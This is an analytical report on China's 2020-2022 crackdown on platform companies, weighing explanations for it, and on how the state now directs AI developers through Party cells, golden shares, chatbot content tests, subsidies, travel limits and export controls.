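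The monthly number of investments in the affected industries fell by 22.66% relative to other industries, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the fall in investment came from early funding, which founders need before they can show that an idea works. The companies that did start were less likely to copy the platforms' business models. Rong and colleagues think investment fell, even though restraining a dominant company should make room for competitors, because investors no longer knew which kinds of business the government would allow to grow.

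The exact percentages are uncertain. The Didi investigation and other measures fell in the same period and affected some of the same industries, so the estimate probably includes their effects as well as those of the guidelines. If investors moved their money from the affected industries to the unaffected ones, the gap overstates the country's overall loss. The estimate could also be too low, because the "before" period includes three months after Ant's listing collapsed, when investors may already have been nervous.

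Fortune (2024), citing a Financial Times report, described a much steeper fall, from 51,302 companies founded in China in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Both numbers came from the research firm IT Juzi, whose founder later called the data inaccurate, according to Yicai's *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (2024). The 2023 figure may include only the new companies that the firm had recorded over a specific period. The number of start-ups and their funding probably did fall, but these figures can't show by how much.

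The tutoring ban did more damage within its own industry. A study summarised in VoxChina's *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* roughly estimates that China lost more than 3 million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over eighteen months. Hiring and new firm creation were still depressed at the end of 2022.

### How the crackdown eased

In April 2022, with Shanghai under lockdown and the economy slowing, the Party's Politburo promised to complete the "rectification" of platform companies and support their healthy development. New investigations became rarer from the middle of the year, although Didi's fine was still to come. In January 2023 Didi announced that it could register new users again.

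That same month, Ant changed its voting arrangements so that no shareholder controlled the company. Ma's share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%, but he and the other shareholders kept the same financial interests in Ant.

Regulators imposed the last large penalties on 7 July 2023. They fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated illegal income, and Tencent 2.99 billion yuan. Fortune (2023) reported that Alibaba's shares rose by more than 6% in New York, presumably because investors saw the fines as the end of the matter. The securities regulator announced that most of the problems in the platforms' financial businesses were solved and that regulators would now move to "normalised supervision", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023).

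The government relaxed its campaign but kept the powers it had built up. It had raised the rank of the competition regulator's antitrust bureau in November 2021 and then increased the bureau's staff by a quarter. A stronger competition law took effect in August 2022, as enforcement was slowing. In 2023 the Party set up its own commission to direct financial policy.

### What the state left alone

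The government never nationalised Alibaba, Ant, Didi, Tencent or Meituan. Ant still belonged to the private shareholders who had owned it before the failed listing, and international investors still held most of Alibaba. The government took small stakes with special rights in some platform companies' subsidiaries, which gave it influence but not ownership of the companies. The tutoring ban came closest to expropriation because it destroyed the value of private businesses, but the state did not take them over.

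The government also did not break the companies up. DW, the German broadcaster, noted in December 2020 that the regulators' demands on Ant did not include a break-up, and a rumoured later break-up did not happen. Alibaba had to stop demanding exclusivity but didn't have to sell its marketplaces, its cloud computing business or its stake in Ant.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, interviewed in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, sees few if any benefits from the crackdown and thinks it entrenched the already dominant companies. The fall in new start-ups supports this view. But Pinduoduo, a younger online retailer, briefly overtook Alibaba in market value in late 2023.

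## Was fear of rival power the reason for China's crackdown?

The Chinese government spent most of two decades helping platform companies grow, then turned on them within a few months. Observers have offered six main explanations. The Party may have feared private companies whose power was beginning to rival its own. Regulators may simply have been dealing with monopolies, risky lending and careless handling of data. Bureaucratic politics may have pushed the campaign further than anyone planned. The leaders may have been pursuing "common prosperity", a programme to narrow the gap between rich and poor. They may have been competing with the United States by steering money into chips and other hard technology. Or Xi may have been fighting members of the elite who stood to profit from Ant.

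| Explanation | When controls should tighten | Which companies should suffer most | When controls should ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of private power | When companies grow harder to control or their owners defy officials | Those with the most money, data and public influence | When companies submit, or a weak economy becomes the greater danger |
| Ordinary regulation | As harm and risk build up | Those that cause the harm, whoever owns them | When companies comply, with the new rules still in force |
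| Bureaucratic politics | After a signal from the top leaders | Those that help agencies to show loyalty and gain powers | When the leaders learn of the damage and send a new signal |
| Common prosperity | After the programme begins | Those that exploit workers or widen inequality | When growth takes priority over redistribution |
| Rivalry with the United States | As American pressure grows | Consumer internet companies, but not chipmakers | When China needs every technology company's help |
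| Factional struggle | Before the leader's rivals can cash in | Those in which his rivals have invested | When those rivals have lost influence |

The campaign eased in 2022, when China's economy was slowing, and most of these explanations allow for some easing in a slowdown. When the campaign began and which companies it targeted are therefore better evidence of the motive.

### The evidence for fear

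Reports about Xi himself are the most direct evidence. In November 2020 the Wall Street Journal, citing Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, reported that he had personally decided to stop Ant's listing (Malay Mail, 2020). According to Business Insider's *China's Xi Jinping personally halted Ant's record-breaking $37 billion IPO* (2020), the Journal also described Xi as having little tolerance for big private businesses whose wealth and power threaten his authority. But it was unclear whether Xi or another official had first suggested the halt. Malay Mail and Business Insider both rely on the same unnamed officials, and a leader might also stop such a large listing because he was worried about the banks.

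Official language also suggests a political concern. CGTN's *China vows to strengthen anti-monopoly efforts in 2021* (2020) reported that on 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". The South China Morning Post's *China targets monopolies in warning to keep big capital in check* reported that the Politburo had never specifically targeted the expansion of capital before.

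Xi explained the idea in a December 2021 speech, which a Party journal published the following May. In a translation of *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development* (Xi, 2022), he complained that in some areas capital had "expanded in a disorderly way, manipulated arbitrarily, and made huge profits". He wanted "traffic lights" for capital, so that "capital predators" could not act recklessly, and called this "a major political and economic issue". In April 2022 he told the Politburo that the regulation of capital "matters to our national security and social stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses healthy development of capital in China* (2022). But he also praised capital's contribution to growth, and in the earlier speech he had stressed that he wanted capital to keep developing, but in an orderly way.

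The slogan also has a more ordinary meaning. *Disorderly Expansion of Capital*, an article from the Development Research Center of the State Council, a government think tank, applies it to companies that borrow too much, evade financial rules or buy their way into unrelated industries, as when an air-conditioner maker invests in mobile phones. The article lists five risks, all economic, and notes that many state-owned enterprises behave this way too. A government think tank would be very unlikely to publish an admission that the Party feared billionaires, so the omission proves little. The article also calls expansion disorderly when it "deviates from national policy goals", a criterion political enough to worry any independent owner.

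However, the slogan can't show why the campaign began. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China pointed out in a DigiChina forum (2023) that the slogan appeared only after the campaign had started. The Shanghai exchange had already suspended Ant's listing when the slogan appeared.

The pressure on Alibaba's media business is harder to explain without fear of rival power. In March 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, worried about Alibaba's influence on public opinion, had asked it to sell media holdings. Alibaba owned the South China Morning Post and a large stake in Weibo, a Twitter-like social network. Concerns about bank loans, exclusive contracts or chips would not explain this request. But the report again relied on unnamed sources, and the Party restricts media ownership in general, so officials may have been applying an old principle to a company that had become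 too large to exempt.

Some scholars also link the crackdown to the 20th Party Congress of October 2022, where Xi secured a third term as leader. Taming the platforms beforehand could have removed a possible source of opposition and pleased the public. The timing is weak evidence, however, because Congresses take place every five years, and a campaign that lasts almost two years has a good chance of preceding one by coincidence. The leaders also promised to support the platforms six months before the Congress, when a nervous ruler would have had strong reason to keep up the pressure. Perhaps Xi already felt secure by then, but the same theory would then explain both harshness and leniency.

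The choice of targets fits fear of private power better. The largest platforms combined money, data and daily contact with hundreds of millions of people. A lecturer at Leiden University who contributed to the DigiChina forum asks why Tencent and Didi suffered if Jack Ma was the target. This is a good objection to the theory of a personal feud, but the Party could still have feared powerful companies in general. The leaders were not attacking private business as such. The lecturer notes that the campaign hardly touched robotics, chips, biotechnology or corporate software, and that venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021.

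The long delay before the crackdown is what fear of rival power explains least well. In *Reigning in the Titans*, a master's thesis on Alibaba, Wieprecht (2024) objects that a desire for political control can't explain why the government left the platforms largely unregulated until 2020, when they had already amassed great economic power and data. One could reply that Ma's speech changed how the leaders saw that power, because he had used his fame to challenge officials in public. This is plausible, but it would mean that the companies' size alone did not set off the campaign.

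### What regulators wanted before Ma spoke

The central bank's objections to Ant predated the speech by at least two years. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022), a study of the crackdown, reports that the central bank was drafting stricter capital and risk rules for financial technology companies in 2018. The bank was more exposed than other regulators because it might have to rescue banks that got into trouble, and banks supplied almost 98% of the money Ant lent. Investors were also valuing Ant as a technology company, at about four times the earnings multiple they would pay for a bank, and the regulators feared a bubble. They had recently seen peer-to-peer lending collapse, which cost investors about 800 billion yuan, according to the DigiChina forum.

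Officials had been preparing in other areas too. They began drafting the privacy law in 2018. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a list of abuses in the platform economy and named the ministries that would deal with them, as The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* recounts. According to East Asia Forum, the authorities also warned Alibaba and JD.com about exclusive contracts that year, four years after JD.com first complained about Alibaba. The competition regulator published amendments to the Anti-Monopoly Law in January 2020, as Wang (2020) notes in *China's antitrust protection efforts to strengthen economy*.

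The public had its own reasons to complain. Drivers had raped and murdered several women who used Didi's lift-sharing service, and food delivery companies set such tight deadlines that couriers had traffic accidents. In 2020 a restaurant association in Guangdong accused Meituan of sharply raising its commission during the pandemic.

Governments that did not fear for their survival acted on similar problems. American regulators sued Google and Facebook, and the European Union investigated Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. China's privacy law borrows many terms and procedures from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and its new competition rules define the largest platforms much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. Democratic governments may also worry about the political power of large companies, so the comparison doesn't rule out that motive in China. But it shows that a government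 can adopt many of the same rules without fearing for its survival.

Ordinary regulation as an explanation also fits what happened after the political campaign ended. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes a new list of 49 prohibited practices for platforms, including price controls and the manipulation of rules. The authorities have been testing the list in the hotel and restaurant industries since October 2025. Officials were still tightening competition rules about three years after the last large fines on Ant and Tencent, when the platforms no longer looked like a political danger.

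But long preparation doesn't explain why the pace changed so suddenly. In its annual work report in May 2020, the government still promised "accommodative and prudential regulation" of innovation. The State Council's think tank concedes that regulators rarely took targeted measures before the last quarter of 2020, and that the many measures they took afterwards looked like an emergency response. The regulators evidently had their plans ready but lacked either the will or the permission to carry them out.

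### How cautious regulators become aggressive

Zhang explains this change with the "dynamic pyramid" model, which she developed in her book *High Wire* (2024). The model's three elements are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

The hierarchy places the top leaders above regulators, companies and the public. The leaders are generalists who depend on the regulators for information, and the regulators' careers depend on pleasing the leaders. As long as the leaders want growth, a regulator who attacks a successful company takes a risk, so regulators do little and report few problems. Censorship also suppresses the public's complaints. The problems grow until a crisis or scandal brings them to the leaders' attention.

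The leaders then signal that they want action, and the regulators' incentives reverse. Each agency can now prove its loyalty and gain powers by being tough, and the courts rarely restrain any of them. This produces the second element, volatility. The third element is fragility. Investors become alarmed, but news of the damage reaches the leaders slowly, as news of the original problem did. When they learn of it, they loosen control again. In an interview, *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024), Zhang compares this cycle to China's handling of Covid, which went from early inaction to severe lockdowns and then to a sudden end of restrictions.

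The agencies' behaviour in 2021 supports the model. In January the central bank threatened in draft rules to break up payment companies, although it had no authority to enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law, which gave no basis for breaking up a company for abusing its dominance. When the competition regulator fined Alibaba, it also sent a letter making sixteen requests, some on matters outside competition law, such as data and consumer protection. The Cyberspace Administration used the Didi affair to gain a say over foreign listings by any company with a lot of data.

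Companies still had some influence during the campaign. The draft competition guidelines of November 2020 would have let regulators in some cases skip the difficult step of defining a market, and made it easier to treat a company's data as something competitors needed access to. The final version left out both provisions and gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. If leaders had been determined to break the platforms' power, they would probably not have let regulators drop these provisions.

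Zhang wrote in The Japan Times that the logic of bureaucratic politics made the failure of Ant's listing inevitable. That seems too strong, since the securities regulator had approved the listing, which was only two days away. The model also explains the size of regulatory swings better than it explains why the leaders signal a change. Zhang told Hendrix that "genuine regulatory concern" was the main reason, but she also saw a political element. She said the quarrel over Ant showed the leaders that technology companies had become "so powerful and so successful and so pervasive" that they needed to be brought under control. Fear of private power is part of her explanation, but she gives it less weight than financial risk.

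A related argument attributes differences between the cases to how centralised each field of regulation was after the 2018 reorganisation of regulators. A field is more centralised when fewer agencies can block a decision, when the lead agency depends less on other departments, and when it is closer to the Party. Finance remained the least centralised of the three main fields, and its regulators clashed over Ant. Competition law came next, and the single state agency responsible for it issued a reasoned decision against Alibaba. Data security was the most centralised, and its agency, which belonged to both Party and state, pursued a swift, partly secret case against Didi.

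By comparison, several agencies continued to share responsibility for working conditions on the platforms, and the leaders' calls for better treatment of workers led to little enforcement. This suggests that such calls were not enough without centralisation. But a handful of cases can't establish how much centralisation mattered, and the secrecy over Didi may have had more to do with national security than with the agency's structure.

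The reorganisation gave the leaders the means for a crackdown, but it doesn't show why they wanted one. Fear of the platforms was probably not the main reason for the reform, which covered more than eighty central departments, as well as the armed forces and local government. In a review of *High Wire* in the journal Pacific Affairs, Yukyung Yeo finds it puzzling that Zhang describes the Cyberspace Administration as both short of resources and a politically powerful "supra-regulator". If the agency's strength came mainly from its closeness to Xi, it moved quickly against Didi more because of politics than because of rivalry with other agencies.

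### Inequality and competition with the United States

Weak enforcement on working conditions also counts against the common prosperity explanation. A government that mainly wanted to help poorer people would have made couriers and drivers a priority. The timing doesn't fit well either, because common prosperity became a prominent campaign only in August 2021, after regulators had halted Ant's listing, fined Alibaba and begun to investigate Didi.

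In his speech that December, Xi treated common prosperity and the control of capital as separate issues. He wanted to make the economic "cake" bigger before dividing it well, rejected "forced donations" from companies, and warned that generous welfare had produced "lazy people" in Latin America. These positions don't fit a plan to confiscate fortunes. Still, common prosperity may have made the campaign more popular. Zhang thinks the government was trying to win mass support when it pressed platforms to charge small merchants less and treat couriers better. If so, the campaign protected the Party by pleasing the public, whether or not the Party feared the companies.

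Rivalry with the United States explains more about which companies escaped the crackdown. American sanctions on the Chinese technology companies Huawei and ZTE had shown how much China depended on foreign chips. In December 2020 Tang Jianwei, an economist at Bank of Communications, told clients that the government wanted big technology companies to pursue "basic scientific research" instead of monopoly profits, the South China Morning Post reported. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, also carried the view that the campaign was partly meant to redirect money. Alibaba and Baidu responded by increasing their investment in chip design and AI, according to an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who wrote for the DigiChina forum.

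Fear of rival power fits the case of Didi, whose New York listing raised fears about foreign access to its data, but it fits Ant poorly. China had created a new technology exchange in Shanghai to attract companies away from American markets, and Ant's record listing would have been the exchange's greatest success. A government concerned mainly with the United States would have wanted the listing to go ahead, perhaps after fixing the rules on lending. The crackdown also left Alibaba and Tencent with less money for research, and Zhang told Hendrix that it probably widened the gap between Chinese and American technology companies. This damage doesn't disprove the motive, because leaders can misjudge a policy's consequences.

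The adviser also attributes the later easing partly to American export controls, which made China need all its technology companies. The controls can only explain why the easing continued, because the Politburo had already changed its tone in April 2022, six months before the United States introduced its most sweeping controls on chips.

### Ant's well-connected investors

In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal gave another reason for the halt. One of its reporters wrote that the listing would have enriched "politically connected families [Xi] views as potential rivals", in a summary quoted by SinoInsider's *In Jack Ma’s Ant IPO, Political and Economic Problems Intertwine for Xi* (2021). The Journal's sources said a government investigation had found that Ant's prospectus obscured the complexity of its ownership. One early investor was Boyu Capital, which played a key role when Ant raised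 $14 billion privately in 2018. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant’s IPO* notes that one of Boyu's partners was Jiang Zhicheng, a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin, many of whose allies Xi had purged.

If this account is right, Xi was protecting himself from other members of the elite, and Ant mattered because it was a source of their money. He would have had good reason to worry about them, since insiders remove far more autocrats than popular uprisings do, according to Svolik's figures. The timing also fits, because a listing would have made it much easier for the investors to turn their shares into cash.

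Several facts count against this explanation. Zhang notes that China's national pension fund and several large state-owned banks and investment companies had also invested in Ant, so the halt hurt the state as well. The families also kept their shares, although these were now worth much less. Chinese technology companies routinely sold stakes to the political elite to gain protection, so a search of any large platform's investors would have a good chance of finding a rival's relatives.

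The account also explains little about the rest of the campaign. The China Story describes an academic who was convinced that Tencent got into trouble because it had promoted favourable news about Li Keqiang, then the premier. An imaginative observer can come up with a similar factional story for almost any company.

### Motives in a closed system

The Journal's first report on Ant stressed Xi's anger at Ma, and its second, three months later, stressed his suspicion of Ant's investors. Xi may well have felt both, but the officials who talked to the newspaper may also have had reasons to prefer one version, and outsiders have no minutes or testimony to check it against. Research is also getting harder. Wieprecht reports that the Chinese government has become more reluctant to disclose information, has restricted companies that supply data, and did not renew the visas of some foreign researchers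 and reporters after the pandemic.

The China Story argues that Western observers favour tales of palace intrigue because these confirm what they already believe about authoritarian rulers. It recommends reading the dull policy documents instead, where it finds no single cause and little sign of coordination between agencies. This is good advice, but officials write policy documents to justify what they do, so a researcher who relies on them will find mostly respectable reasons. Xi may also not separate protecting the Party's power from protecting the country. If he believes that only the Party can keep China stable, he will see a company that defies it as a danger to the country.

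The answer also depends on which measures are being explained. An Asia Society researcher in the DigiChina forum warns against seeing a "single master plan" in everything that happened at the same time. The restrictions on video games, for instance, had more to do with ideology and censorship, so they are poor evidence of why the Party cracked down on the platforms.

Most of the six explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the crackdown. Regulators had wanted most of the new rules for years. The reorganisation of 2018 gave them the power to act, and their desire to please the leaders made them act harshly. These factors don't explain why the leaders gave the signal in late 2020. Fear of private power, alarm about the banks and suspicion of Ant's investors could all have played a part in that decision. The explanations conflict only in their stronger versions. For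 example, if the leaders had designed the whole campaign to break private power, the agencies' excesses would have been part of the plan rather than the overreach that Zhang describes.

### How much the survival explanation can bear

Regime survival explains some cases better than others. It adds little to an account of Alibaba's fine, which ordinary competition law explains well. Didi's case is harder to judge. The privacy violations and the fear of foreign access to data are enough to explain an investigation, but perhaps not its speed or the accusation of "feigning compliance". That accusation suggests that the company's disobedience mattered in itself.

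Fear of private power deserves more weight in Ant's case. Financial risk explains why regulators wanted Ant to hold more capital and separate its businesses, but it explains less well why they let the listing get so far and then stopped it ten days after a speech. The later changes also went beyond making Ant safer. In the DigiChina forum, a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and could keep only 35% of its credit-scoring business, and that Ma lost control of the company. Bringing in state shareholders raised capital, as a bank regulator might want, but it also gave owners whom the Party could direct partial control over Ant's data and lending.

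Fear of rival power best explains the request that Alibaba sell its media holdings. The state's small shareholdings in some platforms, which outlasted the campaign, also fit this explanation because they can bring board seats and influence over content. Both measures would help a government worried about who could shape public opinion, but they do little to prevent bad loans or lower prices.

Fear of rival power was probably one cause among several. It helps explain why the leaders allowed such a severe campaign and why they wanted lasting influence over data and media, but most of the specific rules would make sense without it. This judgement relies heavily on the Wall Street Journal's reports about Xi, Ant's investors and Alibaba's media holdings, all of which used unnamed sources. If those reports were wrong, the main evidence of fear would be the choice of targets, a slogan that officials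 also used for air-conditioner makers, and the state's new shareholdings.

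## How does China control its AI companies now?

Several companies that went through the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 now build AI. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. They compete with younger developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The party-state has left these companies mostly in private hands but has many ways to direct them.

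| Instrument | Who applies it | What it lets the state do | Motive it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisations | Party members on the staff | Watch managers and pass on policy | Regime survival |
| Golden shares | State investment funds | Appoint a director, influence content | Regime survival |
| Registration and content rules | Internet regulator | Keep a chatbot from the public until it passes tests | Regime survival, with some public protection |
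| Funds, chips and electricity | Central and local government | Reward companies and steer their purchases | National security and growth |
| Travel approval | Several government departments | Keep specialists in the country | National security, perhaps also regime survival |
| Review of foreign takeovers | State planning agency | Undo a sale | National security |
| Export controls | Commerce and science ministries | License or forbid transfers of technology | National security |
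| Data inspections | Internet regulator | Question staff, withdraw a product | National security, perhaps also regime survival |

### The Party inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and company law requires the firm to provide what the organisation needs. In a private company, the organisation promotes the Party's policies, supervises the company's compliance with the law and leads the trade union, among other tasks, but it doesn't run the business. By the Party's count, about 73% of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017.

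In April 2018 regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke-sharing app for vulgar content. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in a public letter, promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company, and said he would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. But outsiders rarely learn what a company's Party committee asks for, so it is hard to know whether one has ever changed a decision about an AI model. Some committees may do little more than organise study sessions.

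A golden share gives the state a more definite right. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that the same fund had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A 1% stake can't outvote the other shareholders, so its value lies in the rights attached to it.

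Both stakes are in businesses that distribute news or video. A director there can do little to keep technology from foreign spies, so regime survival is the best explanation for the stakes. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the state bought them before either company had a popular chatbot.

### Honours and promises

On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sat in the front row, weeks after his company's R1 model had alarmed American investors. Jack Ma attended but did not speak. Xi told the entrepreneurs that the private sector's difficulties were temporary, and urged them to love their country and promote common prosperity.

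An invitation like this is easy for the state to give. It gives a founder some protection from lower officials and a reason to stay on good terms with the leaders. Regulators also see it as a sign that the leaders want growth, and in Zhang's model of Chinese regulation they become cautious as a result. But the protection can disappear. In December 2018 the Party honoured Ma as one of 100 people who had contributed to China's reforms, and less than two years later it stopped Ant's listing.

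The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025, promises private companies equal access to markets, forbids arbitrary fines, and bars officials from using criminal investigations to interfere in commercial disputes. It also places the promotion of the private economy under the Party's leadership.

The law may help a company whose local police seize its assets to raise money, but it can't protect an owner from the top leaders, because they also control the courts. For investors, the law is therefore evidence of what the leaders wanted in 2025, but it doesn't limit what they can do later.

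### What a chatbot may say

Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that fined Didi, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025.

A technical standard from February 2024 set out the tests, and a similar national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions included some on China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

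Eight of the 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, concern "core socialist values". The other 23 include discrimination, violations of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A regulator in a democracy might also test for many of these.

The rules exempt companies that develop a model or use it internally without offering it to the public. A model that could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous inside a company too, so officials were probably thinking mainly of what citizens would read. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar contrast between China's rules and California's AI law. California requires companies to plan for the possibility that AI escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules concentrate more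 on information control and data protection.

Officials dropped one rule that would have slowed the companies down. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, an early draft of the rules required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect core socialist values. Developers had trained Chinese models on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which contain material censored in China, and replacing those sources would have taken months. The final rules control a model's output much more tightly than its training data. One would expect this from a ruler who fears both a weak industry and free discussion.

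Censorship has held Chinese AI companies back less than many people predicted. When the search company Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot in 2023, critics expected political restrictions to cripple Chinese chatbots. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since built models that compete on the world market, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes.

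The motive behind a newer set of rules is less obvious. From 15 July 2026 the regulator restricted services that imitate human personalities and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots and workplace assistants are exempt. *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off the features that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories. The rules may protect lonely people from becoming dependent on a chatbot. They also stop companies from becoming the trusted companion of millions of citizens, and the exemptions are consistent with either purpose.

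### Why the state also feeds AI companies

China's governments give AI companies money, customers and cheap computing power. In March 2025 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised funds from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. In September it had reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for China. These subsidies and orders serve a national security aim by reducing China's dependence on the United States, and they also leave companies more dependent on officials.

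*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared state and private investment funds in China. The state funds chose companies that looked weaker at the time but then grew faster than those chosen by private funds, and private investors often followed the state's lead. If officials had put loyalty above ability, one would expect slower growth. The comparison can't completely rule out such favouritism, because a company with a state investor may also win government contracts that a better competitor deserved.

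A regime can have a more direct reason to support AI companies if their products help it stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined this for facial recognition in the 2010s. It combined almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

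It is harder to establish whether these purchases reduced protest. The places with the most unrest bought the most, so a simple comparison could make the cameras look useless or even harmful. Beraja, Kao and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, because people are more likely to protest when it is good and it doesn't depend on a city's police budget. They found that good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial-recognition AI than in places that had bought less.

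The suppliers also benefited. In the two years after winning a contract, they produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. AI companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm.

Access to data probably explains part of this. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that companies developed more commercial software after winning contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras than after winning contracts that gave them access to less data. A company can reuse what it learns from police video to build products for shops or banks.

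*AI-tocracy* measures unrest through news reports, which is its main weakness. If a local government that buys cameras also gets better at suppressing news, some of the measured fall in unrest may be a fall in reporting. The study also covers a technology whose main customers were the police. A company that sells chatbots to the public depends less on the state and can do more to inform or organise the state's critics.

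Later research suggests that other governments buy Chinese surveillance AI for similar reasons. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The paper found no such pattern for AI from the United States.

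Research on language models is more descriptive, and no study with a comparable design has yet shown that the models reduce protest. *The Party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) reported that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had begun supplying automated censorship to other businesses. These services give the Party a reason to want the companies to prosper, as long as it can control them.

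### Keeping people in the country

Since early 2026, some leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended this requirement to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips. Its sources expected more people to be affected, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian.

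*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that the measure is not a general ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted specialists. New national exit rules also took effect on 15 September. They let officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

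National security is the main reason for the travel restrictions. Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to keep expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state companies, and sometimes by their relatives too. The government has now extended these restrictions to private companies because many of China's best AI engineers work there.

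But a founder who can't leave is also easier to threaten, especially if his children can't leave either. The published reports mention both well-known founders and heads of strategically important companies, who tend to have technical knowledge as well as money and influence. Restrictions on people who have only one or the other would be better evidence of the state's motive. Fear of rival power would be a more plausible motive if those barred from leaving included rich owners who knew no secrets, and a less plausible one if they were mostly engineers unknown to the public.

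The restrictions may also harm the industry they are meant to protect. Bloomberg concluded that specialists with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

### The company that tried to leave

The American company Meta's purchase of Manus had increased officials' fear of losing technology. Manus developed an AI agent in China that became famous in spring 2025, and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries were investigating, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties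 to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

Officials also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad broke export-control laws, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Fear of a rival power centre explains the Manus decision poorly. The company was small compared with Alibaba or Tencent, and its founders were trying to leave, so a ruler who saw them as a political danger might have been glad to let them go. Beijing stood to lose the technology, the engineers and the example they set for other start-ups. The state may have needed to punish an escape to keep its power over every other founder, but it would have had the same reason to act if it cared only about American access to Chinese technology.

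### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind both models trained on the most sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

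A wider group of technologies would need licences. According to 荣, a large model would fall into this group if it met any one of several criteria, which include using at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, having at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable values in a model), and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and Baidu has not published it, so its technology would need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also exceed the threshold, but the published versions would not need licences.

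They would be exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The commerce ministry told journalists that it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on government systems with AI-written malicious code, and to keep AI under human control (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Companies that wanted to release a controlled model openly would receive a licence almost automatically.

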